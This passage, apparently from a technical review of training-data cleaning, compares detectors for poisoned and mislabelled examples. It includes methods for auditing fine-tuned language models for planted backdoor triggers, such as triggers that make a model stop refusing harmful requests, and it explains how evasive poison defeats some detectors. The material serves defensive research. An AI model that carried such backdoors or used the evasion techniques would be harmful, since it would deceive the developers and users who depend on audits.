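|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 100% | 14% | 100% | 1% | 1% | 10.3% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 66% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 100% | 92% | 59% | 1% | 52% | 15.0% |
| SCAn | 100% | 93% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
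| SPECTRE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 90% | 7.5% |
| Confusion training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% | 2.2% |

Every detector found the classic patch, so a test with that trigger alone is weak evidence that a method works. Activation clustering did far worse than in its original tests, probably because Qi and colleagues chose the lowest poison rate at which each attack still worked well. Its 66% average is also misleading, because the spread between runs is consistent with two runs that found about 98% of the poison and one that found none. By contrast, *NCCR* reports scores of at least 0.98 out of 1 for activation clustering in all eight of its tests, so the same detector can be useless or near perfect depending on the set-up.

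Good results on one dataset didn't guarantee good results on another. On GTSRB, SPECTRE found none of the poison in four of nine attacks. Confusion training found at least 94% of the poison in all 20 tests on the two datasets, with a false positive rate of at most 3.5%. These figures come from the researchers who invented confusion training, and tests by other teams could well be less favourable.

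### Poison that blends in

Poisoned examples are not guaranteed to form a separate group in a network's features. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade their method, because the poisoned examples would need features similar to those of clean data in a network whose design and training settings the attacker did not control. Later attacks reduced the separation between poisoned and clean examples enough to defeat several detectors, as the table shows.

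Developers may be able to expose an evasive attack by choosing a different network after they receive the data. In one example from Qi and colleagues, a standard network separated an evasive attack's poisoned examples from clean ones much more clearly than a network with about a fortieth as many parameters. Evasion can also weaken an attack. On GTSRB, the evasive patch attack worked only 53% of the time, compared with 100% for the classic patch, although on CIFAR-10 evasion did not lower the success rate.

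Confusion training doesn't rely on separation in the features, but it assumes that the trusted images resemble the clean data and don't contain the trigger. If the trigger were a natural feature, such as a hat on a cat, some trusted images might contain it too. As Khaddaj and colleagues argued, every detector must make some assumption.

### Most flagged examples are clean

Even an excellent detector returns mostly false alarms when poison is rare. If a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned, the poisoned share of the flagged examples is

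$$\frac{\text{TPR}\times\pi}{\text{TPR}\times\pi + \text{FPR}\times(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take 50,000 images, 50 of them poisoned, and a detector that catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 3% of the clean images. It flags about 50 poisoned images and 1,500 clean ones, so only about 3% of the 1,550 flagged images are poisoned.

The number of examples flagged doesn't show whether anyone attacked the dataset. In Tamang's five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, activation clustering flagged 1,731 images in one run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three.

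How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged images. Deleting all 1,550 probably leaves no more than one poisoned image, but it also removes 3% of the clean data, and the clean images lost may be mostly unusual ones. Checking them by hand at five seconds each would take about two hours. A reviewer could spot a yellow square but may see nothing wrong with a faint pattern on a correctly labelled photograph.

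In web text, a much smaller share of the flagged examples would be poisoned. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to poison a 13-billion-parameter model. Its training data had 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. The same detector would flag 248 poisoned documents and 7.8 million clean ones, so about one in 31,500 flagged documents would be poisoned. For even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

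Deletion would still work in principle, because it would leave only two or three poisoned documents, too few for that backdoor. But such a detector would be hard to get. The methods in the table were tested on tens of thousands of labelled images, and most need a network that has already trained on the poison. For a large language model, that would mean paying for pretraining before cleaning the data.

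### Filtering text before fine-tuning

Detectors that compare examples within a class transfer most easily to text that is sorted into classes. Chen and colleagues tested one on film reviews by adding a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelling them negative. Clustering split the reviews labelled negative into groups of 4,798 and 479. Automatic summaries of the smaller group listed the signature alongside words unexpected in negative reviews, such as "good" and "fun". A person could confirm the attack by reading a handful of examples.

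Researchers have also used spectral signatures to check training data for models that process computer code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tests them against attacks that all succeeded 100% of the time, even at a 1% poison rate. The method again processes the data one label at a time. Questions with free-form answers have no such labels, so a developer would first need another way to group the examples.

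Fine-tuning leaves fewer flagged examples to check than pretraining does. The curve that Souly and colleagues fitted implies that an attack needs about 34 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 100,000 to succeed 80% of the time. A detector with the same rates as before would flag about 3,000 examples, 34 of them poisoned. A small team could read them all in a few days, although a poisoned answer may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the attacker's aim.

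### Searching a finished model for its trigger

People who download a model usually can't see its training data, so they have to examine the model itself. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models to test how well this works. The models had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and most were fine-tuned on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. In these tests, the auditor can inspect the parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as no longer refusing harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger or have a clean version of the model for comparison.

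The simplest search worked best. It added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one, and instead found strings that overcame the model's safety training in general.

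These results overstate what an auditor could do, because Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. Searching single tokens also can't cover longer triggers, and 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs. Even a trigger that ranks first may not stand out. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another model, so many ordinary tokens stopped it from refusing that the trigger ranked 345th.

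To separate triggers from general weaknesses, the researchers measured how strongly changes in the input affect the connection between a model's parameters and its internal signal for refusal. Planted triggers sharply weakened this effect, while most of the other tokens that scored well did not. Filtering by this measure removed most false hits and kept nearly all the real triggers, but it didn't reveal every backdoor. The researchers suggest treating a model as suspicious if almost any string can make it misbehave, even if nobody finds a trigger.

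Backdoors triggered by meaning were easier to find by chance. A model trained to misbehave in response to various references to Joe Biden also misbehaved in response to references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so an auditor could find the general topic without guessing the exact words.

### Looking for planted content

An auditor can also search for the output the attacker wanted. BAIT, an earlier scanner, looks for text that a model repeats almost word for word after many different prompts. This works poorly for code because harmless phrases recur constantly and the same security flaw can appear under different variable names. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that BAIT recovered the planted code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when given the code's first token.

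Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the generated programs instead of their exact wording. When a structure recurs, a language model checks it for a security flaw. In tests on 117 models, CodeScan had an average F1 score of about 0.98 out of 1. It needs no training data or access to the model's parameters, but it only looks for types of flaw that the auditor names in advance. The tests covered three such types.

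In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) assume that the auditor knows neither the planted content nor when it appears. In the attacks they study, the model inserts a chosen name or sentence whenever it performs a particular task, such as writing a short verse, without any trigger string. The auditor needs the model from before fine-tuning and a list of possible tasks (141 in this study).

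The first stage gives the original and fine-tuned models the same text and measures how much their next-token probabilities differ on each task. The three tasks with the largest differences go on to the second stage, which samples answers from both models. It raises an alarm if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the original's.

In the main test, the method named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models, but many of the attacks were weak. It found 45 of the 53 attacks that put the planted content into at least 60% of answers. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, which had picked up the phrase "make sure" during ordinary fine-tuning.

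Most of the attacks that the method missed were weak, but it also missed some strong ones. One of these planted the word "Birds" in verses, where the original model already used it. The second stage would have caught eight more models if the first stage had not left the poisoned task off its shortlist. This happened more often when the harmless fine-tuning data covered more tasks. The method was right for eight of 12 poisoned models with 20 such tasks, but for at most two with 40 or 100. A shortlist of ten tasks brought this back up to eight.

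The auditor's list also has to include the poisoned task. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Checking every task on the list in the second stage made the results worse, because each extra task adds another chance of a false alarm. The method then flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task for only 16 of the poisoned ones.

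## What cleaning achieves: mixed datasets and retrained models

A real dataset can contain both annotators' mistakes and an attacker's poison, but most detectors are designed to find only one. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests a single method for finding both, then retrains networks on the cleaned data. The method is based on the observation that a typical backdoor example is also mislabelled. If an attacker adds a yellow square to a photo of a wolf and labels it "husky", the photo still recognisably shows a wolf, so the label doesn't match it.

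### One detector for both kinds

VDC (versatile data cleanser) checks each image against its label in three steps. First, ChatGPT writes questions that should get the answer "yes" if the label is right, such as "Is the object designed for flying?" for the label "airplane". InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model, then answers these questions and describes the image twice. Finally, a program checks each "yes" or "no", and ChatGPT judges whether each description matches the label. VDC removes the image if fewer than half of the answers fit. Each CIFAR-10 image gets six questions, so it stays if at least three answers fit.

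VDC never trains on the suspect data, so poisoned examples can't affect its answers about other images. It flagged the same 2.75% of clean CIFAR-10 images under all six attacks tested. A simpler method that only used CLIP to score how well each image matched its label found 28% to 52% of the poisoned images.

For the mixed test, Zhu and colleagues poisoned 9% of CIFAR-10 and mislabelled another 10%. The table gives averages over the six attacks. The third column comes from separate tests with 9% poison or 40% symmetric noise.

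| Detector | Looks for | Found when only that kind was present | Found in the mixture | Attack success after retraining | Clean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 97.5% | 86.2% |
| VDC | both | 99.9% of poison, 98.8% of wrong labels | 99.4% | 2.0% | 92.2% |
| SCAn | poison | 95.5% | 46.3% | 4.3% | 85.7% |
| Confusion training | poison | 97.9% | 47.3% | 12.6% | 85.7% |
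| SimiFeat, voting version | wrong labels | 98.8% | 75.1% | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Confident learning | wrong labels | 85.1% | 36.3% | 96.9% | 86.7% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that specialised detectors are inadequate for mixtures. This is unfair to the poison detectors. A perfect poison detector that ignored every label error would find

$$\frac{4{,}500}{4{,}500 + 5{,}000} \approx 47\%$$

of the dirty examples, and both SCAn and confusion training came close to that. SCAn also did its job in practice, since attack success fell from 97.5% to 4.3%. Clean accuracy stayed near 86% because the wrong labels were still there. Confusion training's higher average comes mostly from one attack, TrojanNN, which still worked 56% of the time. The other five worked less than 10% of the time.

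Confident learning did get worse at finding label errors when poison was also present. A perfect detector of label errors would score 53% on the mixture, so even if every bad example confident learning caught was a label error, it missed almost a third of the label errors, compared with 15% in the test without poison.

Some of SimiFeat's results are hard to reconcile. With WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, it reportedly found 87% of the dirty examples, yet the retrained network was only 84.4% accurate. When the trigger was a small white square, it found fewer dirty examples, 80%, but the retrained network was 92.4% accurate. The comparison tests poison detectors and label-error detectors only separately, so it doesn't show how VDC compares with the obvious alternative of running one after the other.

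### What VDC misses, and its successors

VDC can't find clean-label poison because the picture and the label agree, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. One of the six attacks, SIG, was originally a clean-label method, but they changed the labels in their version, so VDC's 99.8% detection rate on it is not evidence of how VDC would perform on the original.

They describe VDC as the first universal detector. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management*, had already tested one method on backdoors, other kinds of poisoning and wrong labels, but they tested each problem separately. Their method, DataSifter, learns to predict how accurate a model would be after training on a given subset of the data, then searches for the subset with the highest predicted accuracy. They also proved that no method that scores examples individually and keeps the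 top ones can always find the best subset. For example, either of two photographs of the same rare breed may seem dispensable, but removing both would harm the model.

A general-purpose model may also know too little about specialised subjects. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MISF*, had one classify satellite photographs and identify pet breeds, and flagged every image on which it disagreed with the label. This caught nearly all the dirty images but also about half of the clean ones. Their method trains a classifier on computer-generated pictures of each class plus a few trusted photographs. It then repeatedly adds images whose labels the classifier predicts with confidence, and treats the rest as dirty. It found at least 98% of mislabelled images and at least 98% of poisoned ones, and flagged 3% to 7% of the clean images. They didn't test a dataset containing both, and they describe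 faults that leave the label unchanged as an open problem.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* presents a detector for captioned web images that looks for examples with unusually few close neighbours in a model's feature space. It can filter poisoned and noisy images from CC3M, a set of about three million captioned pictures, in 15 minutes on four GPUs. It also found an apparently accidental backdoor in web data that developers had already used to train popular open models.

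Clean-label poison carries plausible labels, so finding it requires some other clue. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) designed *SAGE* for an investigator who has already confirmed a few poisoned images. It compares every training image with 22 verified ones: two clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and two poisoned images. Across nine tests of attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, and the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. It did less well against four clean-label backdoors, which still worked 13% to 46% of the time. Even two poisoned images may be hard to confirm. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of this kind of poison.

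### How much poison has to go

Zhu and colleagues also retrained networks on CIFAR-10 data that originally contained 4,500 poisoned images and no added label errors. Without cleaning, the attacks worked 98.0% of the time on average and clean accuracy was 93.0%. After cleaning with VDC, the attacks worked 1.6% of the time and clean accuracy was 93.2%. Each cell below gives the approximate number of poisoned images a detector left in the data, calculated from its detection rate, followed by the attack success rate after retraining.

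| Attack and trigger | STRIP | SCAn | Confusion training | VDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, white square | 260: 1.8% | 158: 1.0% | 124: 0.8% | 3: 0.9% |
| Blended, faint cartoon over the image | 3,023: 98.2% | 293: 32.2% | 100: 1.9% | 6: 1.2% |
| SIG, faint stripes | 0: 0.2% | 24: 20.1% | 38: 1.3% | 7: 1.2% |
| TrojanNN, computed pattern | 12: 81.4% | 5: 7.5% | 0: 2.3% | 3: 4.4% |
| SSBA, different faint noise on each image | 816: 79.7% | 338: 17.7% | 76: 3.2% | 4: 1.1% |
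| WaNet, slight warping | 4,328: 94.7% | 408: 5.2% | 218: 2.4% | 2: 0.9% |

In most rows, attack success falls as fewer poisoned images remain. For the Blended attack, SCAn detected 93% of the poisoned images, but the 293 it missed kept the backdoor working about a third of the time. Confusion training detected 98% and almost eliminated the backdoor.

The number of poisoned images that must remain after cleaning for an attack to work varies widely. About 400 did little for WaNet, while a dozen were apparently enough for TrojanNN. TrojanNN's trigger is designed to strongly activate particular neurons, so the network may need very few examples to learn it. When the researchers used a tenth as much poison, STRIP removed all but one TrojanNN image, and the attack worked only 2.7% of the time.

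Which images remain also seems to matter. SCAn left fewer SIG images than confusion training did, yet the attack worked far more often. With BadNets, the detector SPECTRE left about 270 poisoned images and the attack still worked 72% of the time, compared with 1.8% after STRIP left 260. STRIP misses images on which the trigger has little effect on the prediction, and the network may learn little about the trigger from them. SPECTRE had also deleted a fifth of the clean images, which could have helped the attack. The tables give no margins of error, so some of these reversals could be due to chance in a single training run.

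Cleaning may also help vision-language models. In *Backdoor Cleaning Without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-Tuning*, Rong (2025) reports near-zero attack success and normal performance after removing examples on which the fine-tuned model's attention was unusually distributed.

### When the better detector leaves the worse model

Researchers often rank detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random dirty example gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) show that this ranking can favour the wrong method. They studied FLIP, an attack that changes only labels, chosen so that training on clean images imitates training on images with a trigger. Changing 1,500 labels in CIFAR-10 (3%) made a network classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, although no training image contained the trigger.

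In a second version, the attack made the network classify dogs as cats. Confident learning had an AUROC of 0.959, and a method that flags an image if its features are closer to another class's average than to its own class's average had 0.951. After each method was used to delete the same number of images, attack success was 67.3% with confident learning and 25.7% with the other method. Confident learning did worse despite its higher AUROC because AUROC covers the whole ranking, while a developer deletes only the top few per cent, where confident learning had put more clean images.

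The choice of features mattered even more. SPECTRE uses features from a network that has already learned the false labels. To catch 90% of the changed labels in the truck attack, it deleted 8,555 clean images. The class-average method used features from DINOv2, an image model pretrained without the dataset's labels, and deleted only 69 clean images to catch the same share. Retrained networks had 0.2% attack success and 92.2% clean accuracy after the class-average method deleted 2,981 images in total, compared with 1.0% and 90.9% after SPECTRE deleted 10,000.

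Even with the better method, about a quarter of the attack on dogs survived. Some of that isn't due to poison, because a network trained on clean labels also classified 6% of the dogs with the trigger as cats. Catching more poison doesn't always help. When the attacker chose labels to evade a particular detector, finding 45% of those labels instead of 28% lowered attack success by only about 2 percentage points, which could be chance.

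### The cost of deleting too much

Spectral signatures did badly in the VDC experiments. On average the method flagged 49% of the clean images, and accuracy after retraining fell from 93.0% to 86.8%. The attacks still worked 94% of the time. Poison made up almost half of the target class, the situation in which Tamang had seen the method fail. With a tenth as much poison, the method flagged 13% of the clean images and stopped five of the six attacks, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

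A low attack success rate doesn't show how much data a defence deleted or how much accuracy the model lost. Against one clean-label attack, SAGE and a rival called EPIC both reduced success to 5%, but SAGE deleted 897 images and EPIC deleted 20,174. Accuracy was 89.9% after SAGE and 87.9% after EPIC, compared with 94.9% without a defence. Most of that drop probably has a cause other than deletion, such as different training settings, because a third method deleted only 225 images and still reached only 90.1%. In Han and colleagues' backdoor tests, the detector FLARE cut attack success to between 5% and 10%, but deleted so much data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

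Two detectors can delete similar numbers of images but affect accuracy very differently. On satellite photographs with 20% symmetric noise, Chen and colleagues got 86.3% accuracy without cleaning. Confident learning deleted around 60% of both the clean and the mislabelled images, and accuracy hardly changed, at 85.5%. The general-purpose vision-language model deleted half of the clean images and nearly all the mislabelled ones, and accuracy fell to 64.7%. It presumably deleted most of the images in certain classes it couldn't recognise, leaving few examples of them for retraining.

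### Deleting, relabelling and down-weighting

Deleting wrong labels can help a lot when there are many of them. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, cleaning with VDC raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.8% after retraining. The 61.8% baseline is lower than it needed to be, because the network trained for 100 epochs without early stopping, which gave it plenty of time to memorize the wrong labels. But on ten similar dog breeds, confident learning flagged 71% of the correct labels, and accuracy fell from 28% to 18%.

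On CIFAR-10, perfect relabelling would have gained roughly 3 points over deleting the mislabelled examples, since the same type of network scored about 93.6% when nearly all its labels were right. The gain should be larger for small datasets. For example, if Zhu and Kang had deleted the faulty database questions instead of correcting them, only 228 of the 600 would have remained.

Automatic relabelling is riskier than manual relabelling. Suppose a detector flags 100 examples because its model predicts a different label for each, and 60 of them are mislabelled. Deleting all 100 removes 60 errors and 40 correctly labelled examples. If the developer instead replaces the labels with the model's predictions, and these are right for 54 of the 60, six errors remain and all 40 correct labels become wrong. All 100 examples stay in the dataset, but 46 are now mislabelled.

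Down-weighting keeps a suspicious example but reduces its effect on training. In the earlier calculation with 3,000 correctly labelled sevens and 2,000 mislabelled ones, multiplying the loss on the mislabelled ones by $a$ moves the balance to

$$p = \frac{3{,}000}{3{,}000 + 2{,}000\,a}$$

where $p$ is the network's probability for "7". With $a = 1$ it is 60%, and with $a = 0.2$ it is 88%. If the detector wrongly flags some good examples, the network can still learn from them.

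Reducing the weight of suspect examples is less suitable for backdoors. Clean images do little to counteract a trigger, so the network may still learn it, only later. Relabelling should work better if the attacker changed the labels. An image of a wolf with a yellow square, once relabelled "wolf", teaches the network to ignore the square, which deleting the image can't do. Relabelling doesn't help against clean-label poison, because those labels are already correct.

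*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses suspected poison in another way. It separates examples that the network learns in an unusual way, then minimises the loss on the rest while increasing the loss on those examples:

$$\text{average loss on the rest} - \text{average loss on suspected poison}$$

This trains the network to unlearn the backdoor. The later *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP to split the data into clean and triggered examples, then retrains the network on the clean ones and makes it unlearn the triggered ones. The method reportedly works even if CLIP itself has a backdoor.

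A developer can also keep a suspicious image and discard only its label, as in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023), which uses a few trusted examples of each class to start separating suspicious images from the rest. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) first learns features without any labels and then applies a method for coping with label noise. Different methods worked about equally well in that second stage. For text, *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) also treats the labels an attacker has changed as noise, and considers down-weighting and softened labels as remedies.

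The sources disagree about whether ignoring labels helps against clean-label backdoors. The 2022 study found that learning features without labels scattered the poisoned examples instead of grouping them together, which helped the defence. The CLIP-guided study argues that such defences struggle with more advanced clean-label attacks, because removing the labels doesn't remove the trigger. Few studies seem to compare deletion, relabelling and down-weighting directly on the same dirty data, so most advice on choosing between them rests on arguments like the ones above.

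### Filtering text from the web

Developers of language models clean data on a much larger scale, but they mostly remove text that is repetitive, badly formatted or uninformative, and rarely check whether text is true. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the best-known filtered collections, DCLM-Baseline, which has about 3.8 trillion tokens selected from 240 trillion in Common Crawl.

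Filtering usually helps when every model trains on the same number of tokens. *FLUX* (2026) compares three filtered web collections by training a three-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens from each. The models scored 32.14% on MMLU with FLUX's own data, 31.98% with DCLM and 29.88% with FineWeb, where guessing would give 25%. FLUX's lead over DCLM could be chance, but the model trained on FLUX's data needed only 39 billion tokens to reach DCLM's overall score across benchmarks. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than those trained on a random selection.

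These gains don't show that the filters find text like the good examples they imitate. Many filters use a classifier trained to tell a small high-quality set from ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier would give a document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

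where the two probabilities are how likely the document is in each collection. A document can therefore score highly because it is unlike most web text, even if it isn't typical of the good set. As they filtered more strictly, their models mostly improved on exam questions but often became worse at predicting the high-quality text. Training on the filtered web text could even beat training on the high-quality set itself.

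The classifier's training labels can also contain errors. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that adding such errors made filtering substantially worse. Token-level classifiers learned well from poor labels, but document-level classifiers did not.

Filtering can be a mistake when a developer has plenty of computing power but limited text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions. The strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times if necessary. The smallest models did best with filtered text, but those with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with the full, unfiltered sample.

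Sufficiently large models benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, probably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. Strings of random letters did little harm to large models.

This resembles the earlier experiments in which adding wrongly labelled images did less harm than losing clean ones. Filtering replaces poor text with better text when the number of training tokens is fixed, but it only removes text when the collection is fixed and training is unlimited. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens would beat applying one standard filter only at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so filtering still makes sense.

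The result also doesn't extend to false statements. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough pages named Copenhagen. They suspect that such pages are too rare to affect their results. In a small check of four exam subjects, documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

An attacker could make false pages more common. By Graf and colleagues' estimates, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data, but only about 10,000 without filters. A developer who stopped filtering for quality would therefore need another defence against poisoning.

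### What else a list of errors is good for

A developer can use a detector's findings to correct the test set without retraining a model. This makes every later score more reliable, so a few people's work benefits everyone who uses that test. People need to review the corrections, because if a developer deletes every test example on which a model disagrees with the label, that model's score rises to 100% and no longer measures its accuracy. Having a second model check the flagged examples first can reduce the review work. *AutoVDC* (2025) describes a system in which one model proposes annotation errors in images and a vision-language model rejects the doubtful proposals, so people review only the strongest candidates.

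The pattern of errors can also point to their source. Of the 1,500 labels altered in Dey and Islam's truck attack, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 were changed to "deer". Tired annotators would be unlikely to mistake trucks for deer so often. A record of who supplied each label could show whether the errors came from one contractor, one website or one faulty program. Confirmed poisoned examples are also worth storing separately, since SAGE needed only two to find most of the rest.

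### When to change the training instead

Pickler and colleagues note that detecting errors can support more robust training, for example by helping developers select which labels to trust. But developers can often cope with errors without identifying them. Early stopping, for instance, takes almost no extra effort and can prevent most of the harm from random errors. For a single model trained on a large dataset with scattered random errors, paying people to correct every label would probably waste money.

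Cleaning is better than robust training when many models will use the same data, because robust training has to be repeated for each one. It is also better when the errors follow a pattern, because early stopping can't keep a network from learning such errors. Another robust training method, by Jiang and colleagues, helped far less with errors from a real image search than with symmetric noise.
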